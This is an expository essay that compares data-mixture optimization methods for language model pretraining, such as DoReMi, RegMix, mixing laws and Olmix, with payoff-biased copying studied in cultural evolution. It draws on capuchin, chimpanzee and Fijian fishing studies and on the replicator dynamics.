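# Optimizing training data mixtures for benchmark scores, compared with payoff-biased copying

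## Copying the successful and choosing what a model reads

Developers of language models have to decide how much of each kind of text to train a model on. Many now choose the proportions that produce the best scores on standard tests. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how knowledge and habits change as people learn them from one another, describe something similar in humans, who tend to copy whoever seems to be doing well.

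A novice hunter who copies the arrows, diet and prayers of the best hunter in camp cannot tell whether the arrows produced the success. A developer who raises the share of science text in a model's training data, because doing so raised science exam scores in trial runs, has a similar problem. The scores may have risen because of the facts in the text, its worked questions and answers, or its careful explanations. The developer cannot easily tell which, and so, like the novice, adopts them all together. The studies of copying described below concern people and animals, not language models, so the comparison is an analogy, and each part of it needs to be checked separately.

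### Whom to copy

The hunter comes, slightly altered, from a handbook chapter, *Cultural Evolution* (2015). There, a youth in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, sees a rich and admired hunter and has to guess whether the man's success comes from his spears, his hunting grounds, the hour he sets out, the way he shaves his head, or his gods. Finding out by trial would take more years than the youth can spare. Natural selection can therefore favour copying everything about the man, including the useless traits, because this also captures the useful ones.

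Payoff-biased copying is a preference for copying individuals or behaviours that appear to bring higher returns. Some authors call it success-biased learning. The individual whom a learner watches and may copy is a demonstrator. Three other ways of choosing are easy to confuse with it:

- In conformist copying the learner follows the majority, and does so more than in proportion. If 60% of the camp uses blowguns, a conformist's chance of taking up the blowgun is above 60%.
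- Under prestige bias the learner follows the people whom others respect and attend to, without checking how they perform.
- A learner can also judge the behaviour itself. A novice who shoots two arrows at a tree and keeps the one that goes deeper has no need of anyone's reputation or income.

Prestige is meant to be an easily observed stand-in for success, and people rely on it even when it carries no information. In *Adult Learners in a Novel Environment Use Prestige-Biased Social Learning*, Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi (2012) had 113 students design virtual arrowheads and hunt with them for calories. Students could copy any of five other designs. As a cue of prestige, they saw how long other players had supposedly spent looking at each design, but the experimenters had generated these times at random. In the last round, students also saw accurate figures for hunting success. A statistical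 model that used only the viewing times predicted whom the students copied about as well as one that used only the success figures.

The term "payoff bias" is used for two kinds of copying. A learner may copy a technique because it brings good results, or copy a person because that person prospers. Vale, Flynn and colleagues (2017), in *Testing differential use of payoff-biased social learning strategies in children and chimpanzees*, use the term for the first and call it a direct bias, while other authors list payoff bias as an indirect one. The difference matters here because someone who copies a technique for its own measured return has less opportunity to pick up unrelated habits than someone who copies everything a prosperous person does.

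### Why it pays

McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo (2012), in *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning*, give a small model of the advantage. Suppose that a fraction q of the population already behaves in the best way. A learner who copies somebody at random ends up with the best behaviour with probability q. A payoff-biased learner instead looks at two people and copies the one who seems better off, tossing a coin if they look the same. Let e be the chance of misjudging how well any one person is doing. If both demonstrators behave well, which happens with probability q², the learner cannot go wrong. If only one does, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q), the learner picks the right one with probability 1 − e. The total is

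q² + 2q(1 − q)(1 − e).

This beats random copying whenever e is below one half, that is, whenever visible success has any connection at all with the behaviour in question. The weaker the connection, the smaller the gain. Conformist copying, in the same model, means looking at three people and doing what most of them do. Putting some illustrative numbers into the two rules gives the following chances of ending up with the best behaviour:

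| Way of copying | 20% of the population already behave well | 80% already behave well |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one person at random | 20% | 80% |
| Follow the majority of three | 10% | 90% |
| Payoff-biased, one judgement in ten wrong | 33% | 93% |
| Payoff-biased, four judgements in ten wrong | 23% | 83% |

When the good behaviour is rare, copying the majority makes matters worse, while copying the successful helps even if learners judge success poorly. Once the good behaviour is common, the majority becomes a decent guide, and copying it works better than copying the successful if learners judge success very poorly. Payoff-biased copying is therefore useful mainly for spreading new behaviour.

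The model covers one behaviour at a time, and a learner in it either gets the best option or does not. It leaves out anything else the learner copies along the way, such as the hunter's prayers.

### Monkeys and a difficult fruit

A field experiment on wild white-faced capuchin monkeys in Costa Rica shows payoff-biased copying. Barrett, McElreath and Perry (2017), in *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions*, studied a group of 25 monkeys whose territory held almost no Panamá fruit. The fruit has fatty, protein-rich seeds inside a hard husk lined with stinging hairs, and a monkey new to it cannot open it at first. Five adults had grown up in other groups that ate the fruit regularly, and they brought different techniques for opening it. The researchers put out fruits over 75 experimental days and recorded who opened them, how, how fast,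 and who was watching.

They logged seven techniques on 1,441 fruits. The best all-round method was to wedge the canine teeth into the fruit's seam and split it, which succeeded on about 89% of attempts, with a median time of 42 seconds. Biting the corners and popping the fruit open was quicker, at 29 seconds, but worked only 38% of the time. At the start, nobody in the group used the canine method. An immigrant male introduced it, the alpha male and an experienced female abandoned their own techniques for it, and by the end it was the most common technique.

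A technique might spread through a group even if each monkey worked it out alone. The researchers therefore fitted a model in which every choice combines the monkey's own experience with what it had seen others do over the previous 14 days. The influence of others could depend on how often the monkey had seen a technique, how quickly that technique had opened fruit, and the demonstrator's age, rank and kinship. A version with all these influences did far better than one with individual learning alone.

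Barrett and colleagues measured conformity with an exponent on how often a monkey had seen a technique. An exponent above 1 would mean that common techniques attract more than their share of copying. The estimate was 0.38, so a technique seen four times as often had only about 1.7 times the influence, and monkeys copied rare techniques more than in proportion to their frequency. The coefficient for payoff was 1.02, where zero would mean no influence. The researchers call this strong evidence of payoff bias, which is a little generous because the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.84, putting it not much more than one standard deviation above zero. The rise of the canine method fits the payoff account well, but they concede that monkeys could also have adopted it by copying older animals, who tended to be better at opening fruit.

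Social information had an average weight of about 0.14, against 0.86 for the animal's own experience, but it can still determine which technique spreads if monkeys rarely discover techniques on their own. The experiment covered only fruit-opening, so it cannot show whether a monkey that adopted the immigrant's biting technique also adopted any of his other habits.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning* reports payoff bias in nearly every member of another wild primate population, again with wide margins of error. Vale and colleagues let 90 young children and 69 captive chimpanzees trade tokens for rewards. In the main experiment, each group first learned what one kind of token was worth, then watched a trained demonstrator trade a different kind. The chimpanzees based their choices on their own earlier rewards, regardless of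 what the demonstrator had earned. The children seemed to consider both their own rewards and the demonstrator's, but a model that ignored rewards predicted their choices almost as well.

Outside the laboratory, Henrich and Broesch (2011), in *On the nature of cultural transmission networks*, asked Fijian villagers whom they would go to for advice. If villagers had counted someone among the best spear fishers two years earlier, the odds that they would name him for advice on fishing were 9.9 times higher. Their opinions of who fished well were accurate, correlating at 0.84 with catches that the researchers had weighed. But being thought a good yam grower also raised the odds of being named for fishing advice, by a factor of 2.2. Success in one field thus made people more likely to be chosen as advisers in another, though asking for advice is not the same as copying, and a good yam grower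 may well have habits that help at sea.

### What goes into a language model

Developers first pretrain a language model on a corpus, a very large body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. The loss rises from zero as that probability falls from one. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

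The procedure does not depend on whether the text is true, useful or decent. A physics lecture, a prayer and a conspiracy theory all contribute in the same way, as sequences to predict. Training encourages the model to learn whatever helps with prediction, including grammar, chemistry and the opinions that usually go with a certain tone of voice.

What developers do control is the supply. They divide the corpus into domains, which are labelled parts defined by source, topic or format: encyclopedia articles, computer code, legal text, web forums. The data mixture is the set of proportions in which the training program draws on those domains, and the proportions sum to one. If each domain's share simply equals its share of the available text, the mixture is the natural distribution. In symbols, with k domains and weights w₁ to wₖ, pretraining drives down the weighted average

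w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ,

where L₁ is the model's average loss on the first domain, and so on. A larger weight makes errors on that domain more expensive, so training spends more of its effort there.

Because the weights sum to one, raising one domain's weight lowers the weight of at least one other. If science text would naturally make up 5% of a one-trillion-token run, raising its share to 15% increases it from 50 billion tokens to 150 billion and cuts the other domains from a combined 950 billion to 850 billion. If only 50 billion tokens of science text exist, the model trains on all of it three times. The developer who wanted more science has also reduced something else, perhaps fiction or personal blogs, and may not have considered that effect.

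Developers judge the outcome with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might contain several thousand multiple-choice exam questions and be scored by the percentage answered correctly. When developers adjust the mixture to raise the score on a particular benchmark, that benchmark is the target task. They may adjust the mixture by hand after comparing a few trial runs, or use an algorithm to search for a better one.

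Pretraining produces a model that continues text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, and on ratings of its own answers by people or other models, until it responds helpfully and declines certain requests. Any claim about the assistant's values has to account for both stages, because post-training might preserve or mask the effects of a change in the pretraining mixture.

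### Who does the selecting

The people who set the data mixture, and the algorithms they hand the job to, choose what a language model reads by looking at scores, so the model itself is not the counterpart of the novice hunter. Heyes (2016), in *Blackboxing*, includes artificial agents, along with humans and animals, among those that can use rules for deciding when and whom to copy. A robot that watches several others and imitates the best performer would be an example. A language model in ordinary pretraining has no such rule. The texts come with no payoffs attached, and the model cannot reject one in favour of another. It learns to predict whatever text it is given.

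The success signal is the quantity that determines which domains gain weight. McElreath and colleagues point out that learners can also pick up their idea of success from others. In their example, academic writing will develop differently depending on whether scholars judge success by number of publications or by impact factor. Likewise, a developer who tunes a mixture to exam questions has chosen what counts as success, and a different benchmark might have favoured different text.

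The other question is what else developers bring in when they select text for its effect on a score, and whether any of it alters the moral, political and social judgements that the finished model expresses. Text in a science domain also reflects its authors' habits of argument and their views about what matters, so a higher weight on that domain adds more of these to the training data. Among people, a trait can spread because others copy its bearers for something else. Students of cultural evolution call this hitchhiking.

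## How a data mixture is optimized

Whether selecting for a benchmark score also selects for other traits depends on how developers use the score to choose a mixture. They can compare a few trial runs by hand with two or three domains, but this is impractical with dozens, so researchers have built algorithms to choose the mixture. These algorithms optimize different measures, and several don't use benchmarks.

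### One problem inside another

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write the choice of a mixture as two nested problems. Let p = (p₁, …, pₘ) be the weights on m domains, and let θ stand for the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The inner problem is ordinary pretraining. For a given p, find

θ(p) = the parameters with the lowest average loss on text sampled in the proportions p.

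The outer problem belongs to the developer. Among all possible weights, find

p* = the weights for which a model with parameters θ(p) has the lowest loss on the chosen evaluation.

The inner loss is computed on the training text, and the outer loss on other text, such as held-out web pages or the correct answers to exam questions. The model does not train on this evaluation text, which affects it only through the choice of training data.

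Nobody can solve the outer problem directly for a large model, because testing a single p takes a whole pretraining run. Even if developers allowed only multiples of 10%, 24 domains would give them more than 92 million mixtures to try. In principle, they could instead use calculus to find how the evaluation loss changes when each weight changes slightly, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss. But that change depends on every parameter update during training, so the calculation would have to run back through the entire training run.

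The available methods therefore solve an easier problem. Most use a proxy model, a small model trained with little compute, to predict how well a mixture will work for a large model. Some also replace the evaluation with a quantity measured during training.

### DoReMi

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) introduced an influential early method that looked for weights that leave no domain badly learned, without using benchmarks. They noted that Google's developers had tuned the mixtures of two earlier models, PaLM and GLaM, to a set of benchmark tasks. Such tuning might require thousands of training runs, and the mixture might fit those tasks too closely.

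The procedure trains three models. The first is a reference model with 280 million parameters, trained normally on a default mixture. Its losses show how well a model of that size can be expected to predict each kind of text. The second is a proxy model of the same size, and the algorithm adjusts the domain weights while it trains. The third is the large model the developers want, which trains on data mixed according to the resulting weights.

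The work happens during the proxy's training, where each step runs as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of text with equal shares of every domain and computes both models' loss on each token. The excess loss is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss, with negative differences set to zero. The program averages it over the tokens of each domain.
2. It multiplies each domain's weight by exp(η × excess loss), where η is a step size that Xie and colleagues set to 1.
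3. It divides the results by their total, so that they sum to one again, and smooths them by blending 99.9% of each new weight with 0.1% of an equal share. This keeps any domain from vanishing.
4. It adjusts the proxy's parameters, counting errors on each domain in proportion to the new weights.

The rule in the middle is

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × excess loss).

Suppose that three domains start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The multipliers are 1.221, 1.105 and 1, and dividing by their total turns the weights into about 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301. The smoothing changes these by less than 0.0001. The changes compound over steps, so if the excess losses stayed the same for ten steps, the weights would reach about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Normally they would not stay the same, because the extra weight makes the proxy learn the first domain faster, which reduces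 that domain's excess loss. At the end, the algorithm averages the weights over all the steps, and this average is the mixture for the large model.

Subtracting the reference model's loss matters because some text is hard for every model. A list of random passwords has a high loss however long a model trains on it, so a rule based on the proxy's loss alone would keep adding weight to it. A gap between the losses of two models of equal size suggests there is more to learn from the text. When Xie and colleagues ran the algorithm on either model's loss alone, the resulting models scored lower.

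In this method, a domain gains weight when the proxy model does worse than the reference model on that domain's text, whether or not the text would improve benchmark scores. This is more like a student spending extra time on the subjects where they are behind than like copying the successful.

The researchers tested the method on the Pile, a public collection of text in 22 domains. The algorithm raised the share of general web pages (the Pile-CC domain) from 11% to 61%. It cut arXiv scientific papers from 10.5% to 0.4% and full-text biomedical papers from 10.7% to 0.5%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the new weights beat one trained with the default weights by an average of 6.5 percentage points across five tasks, mostly question answering. The model with the new weights reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models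 took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

More surprisingly, the large model predicted all 22 domains better, including those that had lost most of their weight. Xie and colleagues hypothesize that very predictable text needs few examples, very unpredictable text has little structure to learn, and learning the domains in between helps with the rest. The solution is also not unique, since a larger proxy, with a billion parameters, gave most of the extra weight to a different collection of web text.

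The second test used GLaM's training data, for which benchmark-tuned weights already existed. DoReMi started from equal weights and ran for three rounds, using each round's result as the reference mixture for the next. It ended with 51% filtered web pages, 22% conversations and 17% books, compared with 42%, 27% and 20% in the benchmark-tuned mixture. The two mixtures produced comparable benchmark accuracy. A mixture that resembles a benchmark-tuned one can therefore arise without any benchmark, and a high share of web text does not by itself show that someone tuned the mixture to raise benchmark scores.

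### Many small runs and a formula

Developers now commonly treat choosing a mixture as a prediction problem. They train many small proxy models, each on a different mixture, and score them all. They then fit a regression, a formula that predicts the score from the mixture weights, look for the mixture with the best predicted score, and train the large model on it. The proxy models can be trained in parallel, and once the formula is fitted, predicting the score of another mixture takes almost no compute.

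In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 proxy models, each with a million parameters, on a billion tokens each from the 17 domains of the Pile that were still available without copyright problems. This took about 2% of the computation needed to train a single model with a billion parameters. They picked the mixtures at random, some nearly even and some very lopsided, but centred them on the natural distribution so that tiny domains would not get larger shares than their data could fill in a large run.

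Their regression program, LightGBM, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which sorts mixtures by criteria such as whether the share of computer code exceeds some threshold. It can score a million hypothetical mixtures in under ten seconds of processor time. To guard against prediction errors, Liu and colleagues averaged the 100 mixtures with the best predicted results.

The method assumes that if one mixture beats another in tiny models, it will also do so in large ones, which the researchers call rank invariance. They checked this by training 64 models with a billion parameters on new mixtures, for 25 billion tokens each. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. With a simple linear formula in place of the trees, the correlation was 0.88.

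RegMix can take any score as its target. In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues minimized the loss on held-out Pile-CC web pages rather than optimizing a benchmark score directly. They chose this loss because, across the 64 large models they compared, it tracked benchmark results more closely than the loss on any other domain, including Wikipedia, which they had expected to track them best.

The chosen mixture averaged 47.3 over 14 benchmarks. The Pile's hand-set weights averaged 45.1. DoReMi's weights averaged 46.8, though Liu and colleagues had taken them from a slightly different set of domains, which may have lowered their score. Training only on Pile-CC, which is general web text, also averaged 46.8. That simple choice therefore gave most of the improvement over the hand-set weights, and the search added half a point.

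### Data mixing laws

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, were less confident that mixtures keep the same ranking at different scales, citing studies in which the ranking shifts as models grow or train for longer. They also wanted a formula with interpretable terms, which hundreds of decision trees do not provide.

They began with two domains, computer code and web pages, and trained small models on five different proportions of them. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on either domain, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as that domain's share rose. Extended to m training domains, the pattern becomes

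Lᵢ(p) = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(tᵢ₁p₁ + tᵢ₂p₂ + … + tᵢₘpₘ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on the i-th kind of validation text, meaning text kept out of training to measure progress. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that no mixture can remove. Each coefficient tᵢⱼ expresses how training on domain j affects the loss on text i, and a negative value means that it helps. The exponential builds in diminishing returns, because each further percentage point of helpful text removes the same fraction of whatever reducible loss remains.

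In a test with three domains, Ye and colleagues fitted the law to 24 mixtures and predicted the losses for eight others. On code, the predictions were off by 0.037 on average, while guessing the middle of the observed range would have been off by 0.88. On books and web pages, the errors were below 0.01.

The fitted coefficients also show which domains affect one another. Among five broad groups of text from the Pile, most pairs had little effect on each other, and the loss on a group depended mainly on that group's share of the training data. However, training on dialogue improved the prediction of internet text, and training on symbolic text (code and mathematics) worsened the prediction of prose.

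To apply the mixing law to large models, Ye and colleagues chained several predictions together. They trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures for 30 billion tokens. For each mixture, they extrapolated the curve of loss against training steps to the length of the real run, then the curve of loss against model size to a billion parameters. They fitted the mixing law to these projected losses and searched it for the mixture with the lowest loss. A billion-parameter model trained on that mixture needed 73% as many steps to match one trained on the default mixture. They estimated that a model trained on the default mixture would need 48% more steps to reach the new model's final loss. The success signal throughout was the loss on held-out text from the Pile.

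Later laws include scale in the formula. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) predicts the loss from the model's size, the number of training tokens and the domain weights. In the simpler of its two versions, the mixture changes only the floor towards which the loss falls, so the same mixture is best at every scale. In the other version, the mixture also changes how quickly the loss falls, so the best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one. This second version is more flexible but needs more runs to fit.

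*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also includes model size in the law, and reports higher benchmark accuracy with less computation on models of up to 55 billion parameters. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compares a newer law with RegMix, the exponential law and others. The new law produced the best predictions of held-out text in all four experimental settings, but its usual target weights every domain equally and includes no benchmark.

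### A two-domain example

A small invented case shows what the optimizer does with such formulas. A developer has two domains, science text with weight p and fiction with weight 1 − p, and two tasks. Proxy runs have produced these fitted losses:

science exam: 0.5 + exp(−p)

story completion: 0.5 + exp(−0.5(1 − p))

Science text helps only with the exam, and fiction only with the stories, at half the strength. The losses at four mixtures are:

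| Share of science text | Loss on exam | Loss on stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.500 | 1.107 | 1.303 |
| 50% | 1.107 | 1.279 | 1.193 |
| 80% | 0.949 | 1.405 | 1.177 |
| 100% | 0.868 | 1.500 | 1.184 |

The average is lowest where a little more science text would improve the exam as much as it would worsen the stories, which happens when exp(−p) = 0.5 exp(−0.5(1 − p)). Taking logarithms gives p = (0.5 + ln 2)/1.5, or about 0.80.

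If the developer drops the story task, only the exam loss remains. That loss keeps falling as p rises to 1, so the best mixture contains no fiction. Fiction is excluded because it does nothing to improve the remaining score and takes the place of tokens that would, not because it has become harmful.

The last two rows of the table also show that including the second task in the average only weakly favored keeping fiction in the mixture. Removing the remaining fiction raises the average loss by only 0.007, and errors in the fitted formulas could easily obscure a difference that small. Adding a task to the average helps keep text useful for that task in the mixture only to the extent that the text affects the task's loss.

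### Olmix

Olmix uses the benchmarks themselves as the success signal. Chen, Murray and colleagues (*Olmix*, 2026) developed it at the Allen Institute for AI while building Olmo 3, a family of openly released models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

They score a model by how many bits per byte it needs to encode the correct answer to a benchmark question. A lower score means the model predicts the answer better. For example, the answer "Paris" takes up five bytes. A model that gives it a probability of 1/32 needs five bits to encode it, because 32 is 2⁵, and so scores 1 bit per byte. If the probability rises to 1/4, the model needs only two bits and the score falls to 0.4. This score can distinguish mixtures even when a tiny model gets a hard question wrong under all of them, because the probability it gives the right answer still varies.

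The main benchmark set has 52 tasks in mathematics, code and commonsense question answering. For the commonsense questions, the program measures the probability of the answer's text. For mathematics and code, it measures the probability of a solution written by a person. A domain therefore gets more weight if training on it makes those specific texts more probable.

The procedure has four stages:

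1. Sample a number of mixtures around the natural distribution.
2. Train a proxy model on each, and record its bits per byte on every task. Chen, Murray and colleagues used proxies with 30 million parameters, having found a million too few.
3. For each task i, fit the log-linear law fᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ·p). Here Aᵢ is a list of coefficients, one per domain, and Aᵢ·p is the sum of each coefficient times its domain's weight.
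4. Find the weights that minimize the average prediction, with a penalty for straying from the natural distribution and a cap on repetition.

The third stage uses a shorter form of the law that Ye and colleagues proposed. Since the weights sum to one, adding the logarithm of kᵢ to every coefficient has the same effect as multiplying by kᵢ, so the law doesn't need kᵢ as a separate factor. In the two-domain example, Aᵢ is (−1, 0) for the exam and (0, −0.5) for the stories.

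For each task, the law has m + 1 unknowns, one coefficient per domain plus the constant, so it takes at least m + 1 proxy runs to determine them. The Olmix team tried multiples of this number with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. In each case, about 3(m + 1) runs were enough for the chosen mixture to come close to the best one found, and the team recommends that number as a minimum. That is 75 runs for 24 domains, and it would be 54 for the 17 domains of RegMix, compared with the 512 that Liu and colleagues trained.

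The comparison is not quite fair to RegMix, because its decision trees need more examples than a formula with few unknowns. In Olmix's tests, the trees still fitted poorly at 118 runs, while the log-linear law fitted best of all the candidates from about 75 runs upwards. With only 25 runs, another formula fitted best. Olmix suggests that this dependence on the number of runs is why so many papers disagree about which regression is best. Fitting one law per task also worked better than fitting a single law to the average score, giving 0.765 bits per byte against 0.774.

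The last stage solves

minimize (1/n) Σ fᵢ(p) + λ Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ), subject to pⱼ ≤ 4Nⱼ/R.

The first sum runs over the n tasks. The second runs over the domains and is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p equals the natural distribution q and grows as p moves away from q. Setting λ to 0.05 produced better large models than relying on the fitted formulas alone.

The condition at the end is the repetition cap, which limits the run to four passes over any domain. Nⱼ is the number of tokens available in domain j, and R is the number in the whole run. Without a cap, a search may give a small domain so much weight that the run repeats its text many times. The Olmix team cites earlier research that found up to four passes do almost no harm.

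If a trillion-token run in the two-domain example has only 150 billion tokens of science text to draw on, the cap holds science at 60%, and fiction gets 40% instead of 20%, although it is no more useful than before. When Chen, Murray and colleagues loosened the cap from two passes towards no limit with real data, the weight on web pages about software development rose steadily and the weight on literature fell. They infer that literature had received much of its weight because more useful text was scarce. A domain's weight in such a mixture therefore depends on how scarce other domains are as well as how much it helps.

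### What the search gains

Developers keep changing their domains while they build a model, and each change would in principle require a new set of proxy runs. Olmix can reuse old results. Suppose three domains have weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and developers add a fourth. The algorithm keeps the first three in their existing ratio and optimizes only the split between that group and the new domain. If the group gets 0.4 and the new domain gets 0.6, the full mixture becomes 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. This works well unless the new text affects the same tasks as the old. When the team added a large collection of code, for example, they also had to reconsider the weight of web pages about software.

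They tested this over five changes of the kind that occurred in building the Olmo models. The corpus began as web text in 24 topics. Code in 15 programming languages came in, then six further sources, including Wikipedia and scientific papers, and after some revision and splitting there were 64 domains. They judged each method by training models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens:

| How the team chose the mixture | Proxy runs over all five changes | Improvement over the natural distribution |
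|---|---|---|
| New search after every change | 832 | 12.2% |
| Reuse of some earlier ratios | 272 | 12.0% |
| Reuse of all unaffected ratios | 216 | 11.6% |

The percentages refer to average bits per byte, not exam scores. In the best run that reused some ratios, the model took about 20,000 steps to match the final score from training on the natural distribution, which took 61,000 steps, a factor of 3.05.

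These are large savings for a change that adds no compute to the final training run. But the natural distribution is easy to beat because nobody has tuned it, and the comparison uses the same kind of average that the search minimizes. The results show that the optimizer improves what it is set to optimize, but not how the models compare on abilities outside the tasks.

The total variation distance between the partly reused mixture and the natural distribution was 0.127. On the usual definition of that measure, the search reassigned about 13% of the training tokens. At least in this experiment, any side effect on what the model expresses would have to come from that 13%. Other searches have moved far more. DoReMi, for example, shifted half of the Pile's mixture from other sources to web pages.

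### Other routes and their success signals

Merging models avoids the need to train a proxy for every mixture. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train seven models from a shared base model, each on a different dataset. Their method, DeMix, tests a mixture by averaging the seven models' parameters, weighted by the mixture's proportions, and running the benchmarks on the merged model. This relies on each dataset changing the parameters only slightly, so that the changes roughly add up.

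DeMix compared its merged models with 96 models trained on the actual mixtures. With about 211 billion tokens of training, the merged models' rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with those of the trained models, but only 0.59 among the best quarter. Conventional proxies needed 1,344 billion tokens to match the overall correlation. The success signal is a model's average rank on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, code and mathematics, so DeMix selects text by benchmark scores even more directly than Olmix does.

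Online methods change the weights during the main training run instead of searching for them separately. Chen, Miao and colleagues describe several. Online Data Mixing treats the domains like slot machines with unknown payouts, and samples more often from those where the loss has recently fallen the most. Velocitune does nearly the reverse and favours the domains furthest behind a target loss. Data Mixing Agent sets the weights with a separate controller program, which learns from past small-scale runs which mixture changes led to better benchmark results.

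Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Aioli* that many of these methods, online and offline, amount to minimizing an average loss under an assumed formula for how loss depends on the mixture weights. The methods gave inconsistent results because their estimates of the formula's parameters were often inaccurate. Their own method, also called Aioli, re-estimates these parameters throughout training.

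The survey sorts the methods by whether the weights change during training. For the comparison with payoff-biased copying it is more useful to sort them by success signal:

| Success signal | Method | What raises a domain's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain loss | DoReMi, by Xie and colleagues | The proxy model lags behind its reference on the domain |
| Training-domain loss | Online Data Mixing | The loss on the domain has recently fallen fast |
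| Training-domain loss | Velocitune | The model is far from its target loss on the domain |
| Validation loss | RegMix, by Liu and colleagues | Predicted loss on held-out web pages falls |
| Validation loss | Data mixing laws, by Ye and colleagues | Predicted loss on a held-out collection of mixed text falls |
| Validation loss | The newer law in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* | Predicted loss on a target blend of domains falls |
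| Benchmark loss | Olmix, by Chen, Murray and colleagues | Predicted bits per byte on benchmark answers fall |
| Benchmark rank | DeMix, by Li and colleagues | Predicted average rank on benchmarks improves |
| Benchmark results | Data Mixing Agent | The controller expects better benchmark results |

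## Where the comparison with copying holds and where it fails

Choosing a data mixture and copying successful people have some mathematics in common. Under one kind of imitation, the share of each behaviour in a population follows a formula that DoReMi also applies to domain weights. But the formula doesn't show what in data mixing corresponds to the successful hunter, or whether developers are prone to the same mistakes as people who copy.

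### Imitation in proportion to payoff

Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, looked for the best way to copy when people know very little. In his model, each member of a population repeatedly picks an action from a fixed list and receives an uncertain payoff between a minimum α and a maximum ω. Between rounds, each person sees what one other person did and earned, and forgets everything from before the latest round. Schlag asked which rules never lower a person's expected payoff, whatever the odds of each action's payoffs.

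Under any such rule, people either keep their own action or copy the one they saw, since an unseen action might be the worst on the list. Among the rules that qualify, Schlag recommends one. A person who earned x and sees someone else earn y keeps the old action if y is no higher than x, and otherwise switches with probability

(y − x) / (ω − α).

Copying anyone who did better can fail. Suppose hunters can earn between 0 and 10 a day. A safe hunting ground always yields 2. A risky one yields 10 on 40% of days and nothing on the rest, an average of 4. When two hunters, one from each ground, compare results, the one from the risky ground has done worse 60% of the time. More hunters therefore leave the risky ground than join it, and in a large population everybody ends up on the safe ground, even though it yields less on average. Under Schlag's rule, a hunter on the risky ground switches with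 probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and a hunter on the safe ground with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so more hunters move to the risky ground than leave it.

The gap between those two probabilities, 0.20, equals the difference in average payoff divided by the range of 10. The same relation holds for any pair of actions. Let pᵢ be the share of people using action i, πᵢ its average payoff and π̄ the average payoff in the whole population. Adding up the switches between all pairs gives

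new pᵢ = pᵢ + pᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) / (ω − α).

This is a version of the replicator dynamics, a standard equation in evolutionary game theory. A behaviour's share grows if its payoff is above average and shrinks if its payoff is below average. If 20% of the hunters use the risky ground, the average payoff is 2.4, and after one round their share rises to 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.6/10, or 23.2%. Schlag proves that the equation closely approximates a large population over a limited number of rounds, provided people meet at random. Under this equation, only behaviours that somebody already practises can spread.

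### The same formula for domain weights

The replicator dynamics also have a multiplicative form, in which each type's share is multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. *Model 4*, a tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, has learners choose demonstrators with probability proportional to payoff. If trait A earns its bearers 1 + s and the alternative earns 1, the share p of trait A becomes

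new p = p(1 + s) / (1 + sp).

The ratio of A to the alternative therefore grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. If s is 0.1, a trait that starts at 1% of the population takes about 48 generations to reach half.

DoReMi multiplies each domain's weight by exp(η × excess loss) and divides by the total. Edhan, Hellman and Nehama (2021), in *Making the most of potential*, show how an update of this type becomes the replicator equation. They start with a type's fitness f and give the algorithm the signal ln(f)/η. The exponential then undoes the logarithm and returns f. Read in the other direction, this means that

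fitness = exp(η × signal).

The multipliers of 1.221, 1.105 and 1 in the earlier DoReMi example are therefore the fitnesses of the three domains. Their average is 1.109, so the first domain's weight grows by about 10% in one step.

This identity holds for steps of any size. If the signal counts as the payoff, as in Schlag's equation, the match is only approximate. For example, exp(0.1) is close to 1 + 0.1, but exp(1) is 2.72 rather than 2. *On algorithmically boosting fixed-point computations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, exponential updates converge on the continuous replicator dynamics as the steps shrink. Large steps can behave differently. According to *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024), terms that are negligible for tiny steps can play a major role in the long run.

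DoReMi's smoothing, which blends 0.1% of an equal share into each domain's weight, also has a biological counterpart in mutation. If one newborn in a thousand took a type at random, the arithmetic would be the same, and the smoothing constant would be the mutation rate. Xie and colleagues don't draw this comparison. With 22 domains, the smoothing keeps every weight above about 0.0045%, so a neglected domain can recover if its signal rises. Schlag's imitators, by contrast, cannot revive a behaviour that has died out.

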